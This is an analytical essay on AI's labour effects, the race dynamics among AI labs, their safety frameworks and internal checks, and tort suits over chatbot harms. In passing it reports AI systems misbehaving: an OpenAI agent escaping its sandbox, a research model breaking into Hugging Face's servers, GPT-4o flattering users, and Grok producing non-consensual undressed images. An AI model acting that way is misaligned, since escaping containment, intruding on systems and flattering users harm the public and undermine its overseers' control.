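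Siddarth and colleagues conclude that AI is most harmful when it performs at around human level, which is what some companies aim for. A machine that is much worse than a person replaces nobody, and one that is much better brings large savings. Developers could answer that they intend to move past human level quickly. That would increase the savings, but it would not by itself give displaced workers a share of them.

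Displacement and reinstatement don't always balance. They roughly balanced in the United States from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Over the next thirty years displacement sped up, reinstatement slowed, and the share fell. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that automation explains 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality. Most of that automation came before modern AI, so these figures show what can happen, not what will. Weaker unions and more powerful companies also contributed to the change.

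Another economist, Erik Brynjolfsson, argued in *The Turing Trap* in 2022 that companies should build more tools that extend what workers can do. Workers who remain necessary keep their bargaining power and can claim part of the value they help create. He also thinks there is more to gain from new abilities than from automating existing work. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of leisure and pottery, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. He thinks developers automate too much partly because American taxes favour capital over labour.

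There is good evidence that AI can make workers more productive by assisting them. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and less experienced agents gained the most.

But a company that sells such an assistant can't easily predict how it will affect employment. If each agent handles 15% more problems and the number of problems stays the same, the employer needs about 13% fewer agents. If cheaper support leads customers to ask for more of it, the employer may need as many agents as before. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each American bank branch, but banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers did not fall for decades.

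The objection is a good one for general tools such as chatbots, but it is weaker for a company whose stated goal is to replace whole jobs. That company intends the displacement, even if it can't predict the overall effect on employment. Such a company can also choose whether to design for employees who check and direct the work or for employers who want to do without them. Some company leaders promise that governments can redistribute the gains later. Siddarth and colleagues don't find this credible from companies that do little to share power or income in the systems they are building now.

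Two studies from 2025 reached different results on jobs. One of them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline, and the losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. This fits Brynjolfsson's argument, but employers did not adopt AI at random, so the study can't rule out other causes.

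In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The two studies' findings are compatible if employers kept their existing staff but hired fewer beginners. Both studies mainly cover a period when AI answered questions and drafted text, before agents could work for hours by themselves.

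AI companies' own figures from 2026 show how quickly their research work is changing. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, and one team had stopped holding its sessions for helping researchers with technical problems. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

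These figures measure tasks and output, not jobs. AI labs are unusual employers because they have far more ideas than they can try. Anthropic also writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. An AI lab might then run ten times as many experiments, but an insurer with a fixed number of claims might keep 100 of its 1,000 employees and dismiss the rest.

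## Checks inside companies and the pressure of competition

Large AI companies employ people who can object to a risky release, but a company that waits may lose customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI.

### The race model

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions when µ is small.

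A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If both choose the same safety level s, each has a 50% chance of winning. Winning is worth s on average, and losing is worth nothing. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning to about 51%, which adds 0.01 × s to its expected payoff. But in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to fail, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. Lowering safety therefore benefits a team whenever s is above 0.5. Both teams lower their safety until they reach 0.5, and the winner then has a 50% chance of causing a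 disaster.

Both would do better if neither had cut safety. Each would have a 50% chance of winning and succeeding at full safety, compared with 25% at a safety level of 0.5.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster, with µ = 1 except in the last row.

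| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but reduces it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others.

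Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3.

### How well it fits AI companies

Precautions take AI companies time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Companies publish benchmark scores, so they know roughly how capable their rivals are, and the last column of the table probably describes them best. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the first column was closer to reality, since nobody knew how hard the problem would be.

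The model's assumption of a single winner fits AI companies less well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell AI systems that overtake one another every few months, so a company that is second in spring can lead by autumn. A delay therefore hurts a company less than it does in the model. But every team in the model counts a disaster as a complete loss, while a real company may bear only part of the harm it causes, which gives it less reason to be careful.

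The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI system has to be safe in some respects to work at all. Customers can reward safety too, since a bank won't buy an agent that leaks its data. If lost customers cancelled out more than half of the advantage a team gains by cutting precautions, lowering safety by 0.01 in the two-team example would raise the chance of winning by less than 0.005, and neither team would cut precautions.

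But customers reward companies only for safety they can see and want. ChatGPT's users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, and most of the people shown undressed in images made by Grok had not requested those images.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who ranked competition among the most severe of 24 risks. On average, they put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if companies and governments took no further measures, and at no more than 10% if they took practical ones. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the second is a much lower threshold. These figures are expert judgments, not measured rates of catastrophe.

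Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing hostility between AI projects by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. OpenAI's 2018 charter included a promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. The charter left OpenAI to decide which projects qualified.

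### Safety frameworks and reckless rivals

Companies try to bind themselves in advance mainly through safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

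The three best-known frameworks differ in what they cover and in how they deal with a rival that releases a dangerous system without safeguards.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research |
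| Who approves | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal Google councils |
| If a rival is reckless | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | Anthropic may go ahead, but needs further approval if it relies on this argument | Google's own measures may depend on what others do (2025 version) |

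OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", and Fortune (2025) reported that it might now release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. That sounds more reckless than the rule is. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first have to:

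- confirm that the rival's release had really changed the risk
- announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition matters most in a race. If every company followed it, none could undercut another, so only a company without such a rule could start a decline. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearer but not "much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

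Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, since one developer's precautions are worth much less to society if others don't take them. The February 2025 version of its framework added that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't specify what Google would have to show before relaxing its precautions.

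Google DeepMind has also tightened its rules. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version requires some assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical threshold. It also raises the security standard for models that people could misuse.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the firmest promise and later withdrew it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level.

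Smaller changes came first. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it first applied that standard, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. This may well be right, but a company that changes a rule just before it has to follow it will seem to be doing so for convenience.

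On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is based on the company's objection to pausing while other developers continue, and adds that a careful developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that competition had intensified and effective regulation was lacking.

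An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that earlier versions of the company's policy had always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. The employee is right about the text, but in 2024 Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a pause would leave careless rivals ahead, had "not yet arisen".

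The race model gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's argument when only two companies are competing. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a one-sided promise, but we can work out its effect from their assumptions. Suppose that in their first two-team example, one team commits to full safety and the other knows this. The second team no longer has to cut safety as much to get ahead, and its best safety level is about 0.82. It wins two races out of three, and the chance of a disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. With five teams, a promise by one hardly changes how the other four compete, and the chance falls only from 80% to about 75%. Anthropic has several serious rivals, so its argument is stronger than it would be in a two-company race. A real promise could still shame rivals into making their own, which the model leaves out.

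Anthropic replaced the old promise with three conditional ones:

- If it has a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every serious competitor can make such an argument, it will match them, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

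Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. They also don't apply when a reckless rival is close behind. Anthropic may then go ahead on the grounds that it adds little risk, provided it publishes its reasoning about competitors and gets approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

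OpenAI has since called for limits on how much AI can surpass people, which would bind everyone. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes requiring companies to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a violator. In the race model, better information about rivals' capabilities is dangerous without such details, because companies learn how close the race is but nothing stops them from racing. Information about rivals' safeguards is different, because an agreement can't work without it.

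### Who can say no

A framework has little effect unless somebody can enforce it against the wishes of the people who want to launch.

| Check | Power over a launch | Who can override it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch review | Senior executives can refuse approval | The board | Published test results and risk reports, with some parts removed |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Can delay or halt a release | Potentially a reconstituted board | Who the members are, but not what they decide |
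| Anthropic's trust | Elects directors, and must approve a launch that relies heavily on rivals' risks | A large enough majority of shareholders | Who the trustees are |
| Public-benefit status | None directly | Directors, who weigh the competing interests | The company's legal status and stated purpose |
| Internal audit | None, but it can warn the board | Executives or directors who ignore the warning | Usually nothing |
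| Staff | None individually, a great deal collectively | Managers | What people say when they leave or leak |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. They approve their risk report before sending it to the board and the trust. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board has to approve. This lets them act quickly, but it gives the most power to an executive who also has to answer for revenue.

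OpenAI's chief executive decides on launches after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse these decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. In October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California preserved the committee's power to halt releases. Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press that autumn whether it had ever used this power. Even an unused veto could influence what executives propose, but outsiders can't tell whether it does or whether the committee simply agrees to everything.

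Outsiders have had trouble finding out who does the testing at OpenAI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, many of them expecting to follow Altman to Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him, but standing by the decision would probably have destroyed the company it was supposed to oversee. The dispute wasn't over a particular launch, but any board considering vetoing one now knows that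 staff could respond in the same way.

A public benefit corporation has to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This lets directors give up profit for safety but rarely forces them to. In Delaware, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, can sue over the balance. Companies can also drop the status. CNBC first reported in August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had done so by May 2024.

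Anthropic's trust has more leverage because it can elect a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026 it also gained the right to ask for outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. DeepMind has nothing comparable. It spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed.

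An internal audit team is supposed to report directly to the board and check whether the company's safety procedures work, without running those procedures itself. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of its policy and roughly yearly reviews by a third party. The yearly review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so Anthropic could pass it while releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic must get a fuller outside review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one.

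Employees often know about problems first. At least 200 people at Anthropic see each risk report in full, and staff can report violations anonymously, including to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Departing OpenAI staff once risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice in May 2024 after the press reported it. That month Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

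A resignation alerts the public to a possible problem, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next launch. Staff have had more influence when many acted together. Google, for example, withdrew from Project Maven after employees protested. But collective pressure can also weaken a check, as it did when OpenAI employees revolted against the board. Many of them had shares whose value depended on the company's survival, so they weren't neutral judges of the board's actions.

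### When the checks held and when they gave way

In May 2025 Anthropic's policy worked largely as written. The company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with extra filters and tighter security. The following spring, the company restricted Mythos Preview. The policy apparently didn't require this, since it has no threshold for hacking.

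OpenAI's framework slowed the company down in August 2026. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security violation is false. With this rule in place, they would probably have stopped the test that they let continue in June.

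The April 2025 version of the framework even seemed to require OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training under stricter security, but it hadn't yet concluded that the model was Critical, so it arguably stayed within the rule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and the stronger safeguards on 1 September. The company published the model's system card that month, so the delay seems to have lasted weeks rather than months.

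OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from its sandbox. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but has given no figure. It is also rewriting its safety framework now that its models are reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes announced so far make the framework stricter. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why it is safe to continue any major reinforcement learning run before doing so.

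In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed the test. Microsoft first denied this to The New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it and said the board had later approved the test.

Google's treatment of chatbots suggests how much competition can matter. Before ChatGPT existed, Google declined to release the chatbot built by Character.AI's founders. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, two Google reviewers recommended against releasing its chatbot Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their report and played down the risks, according to people who spoke to The New York Times. Gennai said her edits corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks, and that reviewers weren't supposed to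 decide whether to launch an experiment. Google released Bard that month. The arrival of a popular rival is the more obvious reason for the change, though the technology had also improved.

Later objections by staff at Meta to romantic characters under 18, and at OpenAI to the timing of GPT-5.2, had similar results.

These cases can't show how often internal checks work. Companies publicise their own restraint, and overruled employees sometimes talk to reporters, but a reviewer who quietly persuades a team to drop a bad feature, or who gives up before writing anything down, usually leaves no public record. In most of the known successes, the company delayed or limited a product and later released something similar. The delay is still useful if the company spends it improving its safeguards. Voluntary limits can survive great pressure, as Anthropic showed when it gave up Pentagon business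 rather than drop its last two restrictions.

### Harms the frameworks leave out

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot could cause this much harm without any single noticeable event. If it seriously worsened the health of one in 10,000 of its 800 million weekly users, it would hurt 80,000 people. But the framework's thresholds cover capabilities such as hacking, not a tendency to flatter users or foster dependence.

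OpenAI used to test models for persuasion under the framework, but it removed that category on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The category probably wouldn't have stopped the update, because it measured whether a model could change people's opinions and OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o "medium", which was low enough for release. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation that September. The threshold covers misuse that could cause harm on a severe scale, so it probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that makes some of its users dependent either.

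Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that focusing on the misuse of advanced capabilities sidelines harms that are already happening. Their first draft had the same focus, but they widened it after workshops with outside experts. Their list now includes manipulation, discrimination, economic disruption and sexual images made without consent. The last category would have covered the pictures Grok made when X's users began digitally undressing strangers on a large scale in December 2025. That same month, METR counted xAI among the companies with a published safety policy.

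One argument for keeping frameworks narrow is that a long list of dangers could distract a company from the few that might kill millions. Anthropic says it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance after the GPT-4o episode. But companies could keep their frameworks narrow and still treat widespread harm to users as seriously as weapons. For example, they could publish the level of harm at which they would withdraw a feature, and require the board's approval to keep it running above that level.

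## Lawsuits and liability after the harm

A company whose safety framework omits a harm may still have to pay for it if the victims sue. Most of these suits rely on tort law, which lets people recover money for injuries that others wrongly cause. The prospect of paying can also make a company more careful, provided victims can prove their cases and the company has enough money to pay them.

### What a claimant has to prove

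In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. The usual way to prove the failure is to point to a feasible precaution that the company did not take.

The best-known test of whether a precaution was worth taking comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L.

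The feature in the earlier example earned its maker $10 million, benefited users by $5 million and cost other people $40 million. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent $30 million of that expected harm. Leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's formula. With the safeguard, the maker earns $8 million, users still gain $5 million and other people lose $10 million, so society gains $3 million overall.

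A company that installed the safeguard would owe nothing in negligence for the remaining $10 million of harm, because it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm however careful it was. The company would then lose money on the feature and might drop it, even though the feature benefits society. This helps explain why Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer.

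Negligence law works less well when the product shouldn't exist. If users gained only $1 million, society would suffer a net loss of $1 million even with the safeguard. But courts usually ask how carefully a company built a product and seldom whether it should have built it at all, even though the second is often the more important capability decision.

Product liability focuses on the product rather than on its maker's conduct. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) distinguishes a manufacturing defect, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode, from a design defect, where the blueprint itself is dangerous. This resembles the difference between a malfunction and a harmful decision about capabilities. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful, but for design defects most American courts weigh the design's benefits against its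 risks, much as Hand did.

Some courts also require the claimant to describe a safer alternative that would have kept the product's benefits. Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California, where the law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. She can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

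Courts have traditionally excluded services and ideas from product liability, so claimants must also show that an AI system is a product. Sharkey thinks it should count as one because it can do harm on a large scale. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability fits poorly when a developer uses a model only internally. Hugging Face, for example, never bought the OpenAI research model that broke into its servers, so a negligence claim would suit its case better.

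### Punitive damages and the Ford Pinto

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. In California, a claimant seeking them from a company must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and must connect that misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* established that a company can act with malice without wanting to hurt anyone. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burning 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected it in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in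 punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. In 1981 the state's Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award, holding that malice includes conscious disregard of probable injury, a standard close to recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*.

Ford wrote the memo now associated with the Pinto in 1973 for federal regulators, who were considering a rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. It compared the rule's cost of $137 million with $49.5 million in benefits to society, using the regulators' own value for a human life. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks across the industry, and didn't deal with rear collisions or Ford's legal bills. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, by the law professor Gary Schwartz (1991), corrected the popular story that Ford had calculated in the memo that it would be cheaper to pay for burned customers than to fix the Pinto. The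 case for punishing Ford rested on the crash tests and how cheaply Ford could have fixed the car, from which the court concluded that Ford had put profits ahead of safety.

Under Hand's formula, a company should compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, but putting that analysis in writing can be risky. The economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish companies that had carried out such an analysis more than companies that had not, so a company could conclude that it is better off not writing one.

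In 1998, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out an economic argument for punitive damages. A company that pays for only some of the harm it does has too little reason to prevent it. If it expects to pay for one harm in ten, the $30 million of avoidable harm in the example costs it only $3 million. It would install a $2 million safeguard but not a $5 million one, even though the $5 million safeguard would save society a net $25 million. If courts awarded ten times the harm whenever a claimant won, the company would expect to pay the full $30 million. In general, damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay.

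American law makes this hard. In 2003 the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Together with the compensation itself, an award at that limit reaches the tenfold total in the example, but if a company paid for only one harm in fifty, courts could not make up the difference. Four years later, in *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the Court barred juries from directly punishing a company for harm to people who are not in the case, whose losses the multiplier is meant to count. The multiplier is also wrong for harms that nearly always lead to a claim. A child's death is more likely to lead to one than a gradual loss of friends, so the two would need different multipliers.

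### The first chatbot ruling

The main AI cases had produced few rulings by mid-November 2026.

| Case | Main allegation | Reported ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A companion chatbot's design led to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims could proceed | Settled |
| Raine and related California cases | ChatGPT's design caused deaths and psychological harm | One judge should manage the cases together | Pending |
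| Florida against OpenAI | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | None on the request to restrict new models | Pending |
| Eight more states against OpenAI | OpenAI made false safety claims and misused children's data | None | Pending |
| Four non-profits against five AI developers | Frontier development is an unlawful business practice | None | Pending |

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

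Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as the lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. Google employees had warned in 2021 that people might read too much into a chatbot's words, and Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. She rejected a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

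The companies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, the Free Speech Center reports, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises both main parts of the ruling. It argues that words strung together are obviously speech, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing its output.

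Goldman is probably right that the words are speech, but that doesn't settle whether the law protects them. The law professor Mary Anne Franks points out in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Courts can also separate design from content for some features. For example, a court can decide whether a company should have checked users' ages without judging any particular sentence. Flattery is harder to separate because it consists entirely of what the chatbot says. A claimant could instead challenge the company's choice of reward signal, which came before the flattery, but she would still need to show what that signal led the chatbot to say to her.

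No jury considered these arguments. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy reported for CNN that the terms were not immediately available. A settlement doesn't establish that the product was defective, and if its terms stay secret, other companies learn little about what such a design might cost them.

American platforms often invoke Section 230, a law that shields them from liability for what their users post. This defence is weaker for a chatbot because the chatbot writes its own replies. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots.

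### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence. Their lawyers called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices," according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025).

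The family also proposed a safer design. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their allegation that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If the allegation is true, blocking was technically feasible, but it may not have been the best response, because cutting off a suicidal teenager could also be dangerous. A jury might be more persuaded by a design that kept the boy talking while alerting someone who could help.

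OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also says the family's complaint quoted selectively from his chats (*Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, 2025). The company submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them secret.

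If the count of referrals is accurate, it is important evidence that the safeguards worked at least sometimes, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote in between. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are another possible explanation for his death, but they would not excuse OpenAI if he would have survived without ChatGPT's replies. Tort law generally holds wrongdoers responsible even when the person they injure is unusually vulnerable.

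OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product, noting that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to an account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. This is the weakest part of its defence, because a company that prohibits something has foreseen that people might do it, and a maker normally has to design for foreseeable misuse. The defence would be more convincing if Adam had taken elaborate steps to defeat good safeguards.

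On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated Matthew Raine's case with eleven others, so that one judge can handle the evidence and legal questions they share. OpenAI supported coordination and Raine opposed it. The order also paused his case, one of the oldest, until the new judge took over. Five of the first eight suits concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers who asked for coordination blamed a combination of features: memory of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, prompts to keep talking and constant availability.

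By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances, which is reasonable advice that also applies to OpenAI's own filings.

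Causation will probably be the hardest issue. Courts long treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the causal link to anyone else's wrongdoing, although many now make exceptions when the suicide was foreseeable. The claimant also has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to the particular death. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 vulnerable users would kill themselves anyway, and a chatbot raises the number to 15. On those figures alone, there is a one in three chance that the chatbot caused any given death, so every claim would fail and the company would pay nothing for the five deaths it caused. If the number rose to 25, the chance would be 60%, and the company would have to pay for all 25 deaths, including the 10 that would have happened anyway.

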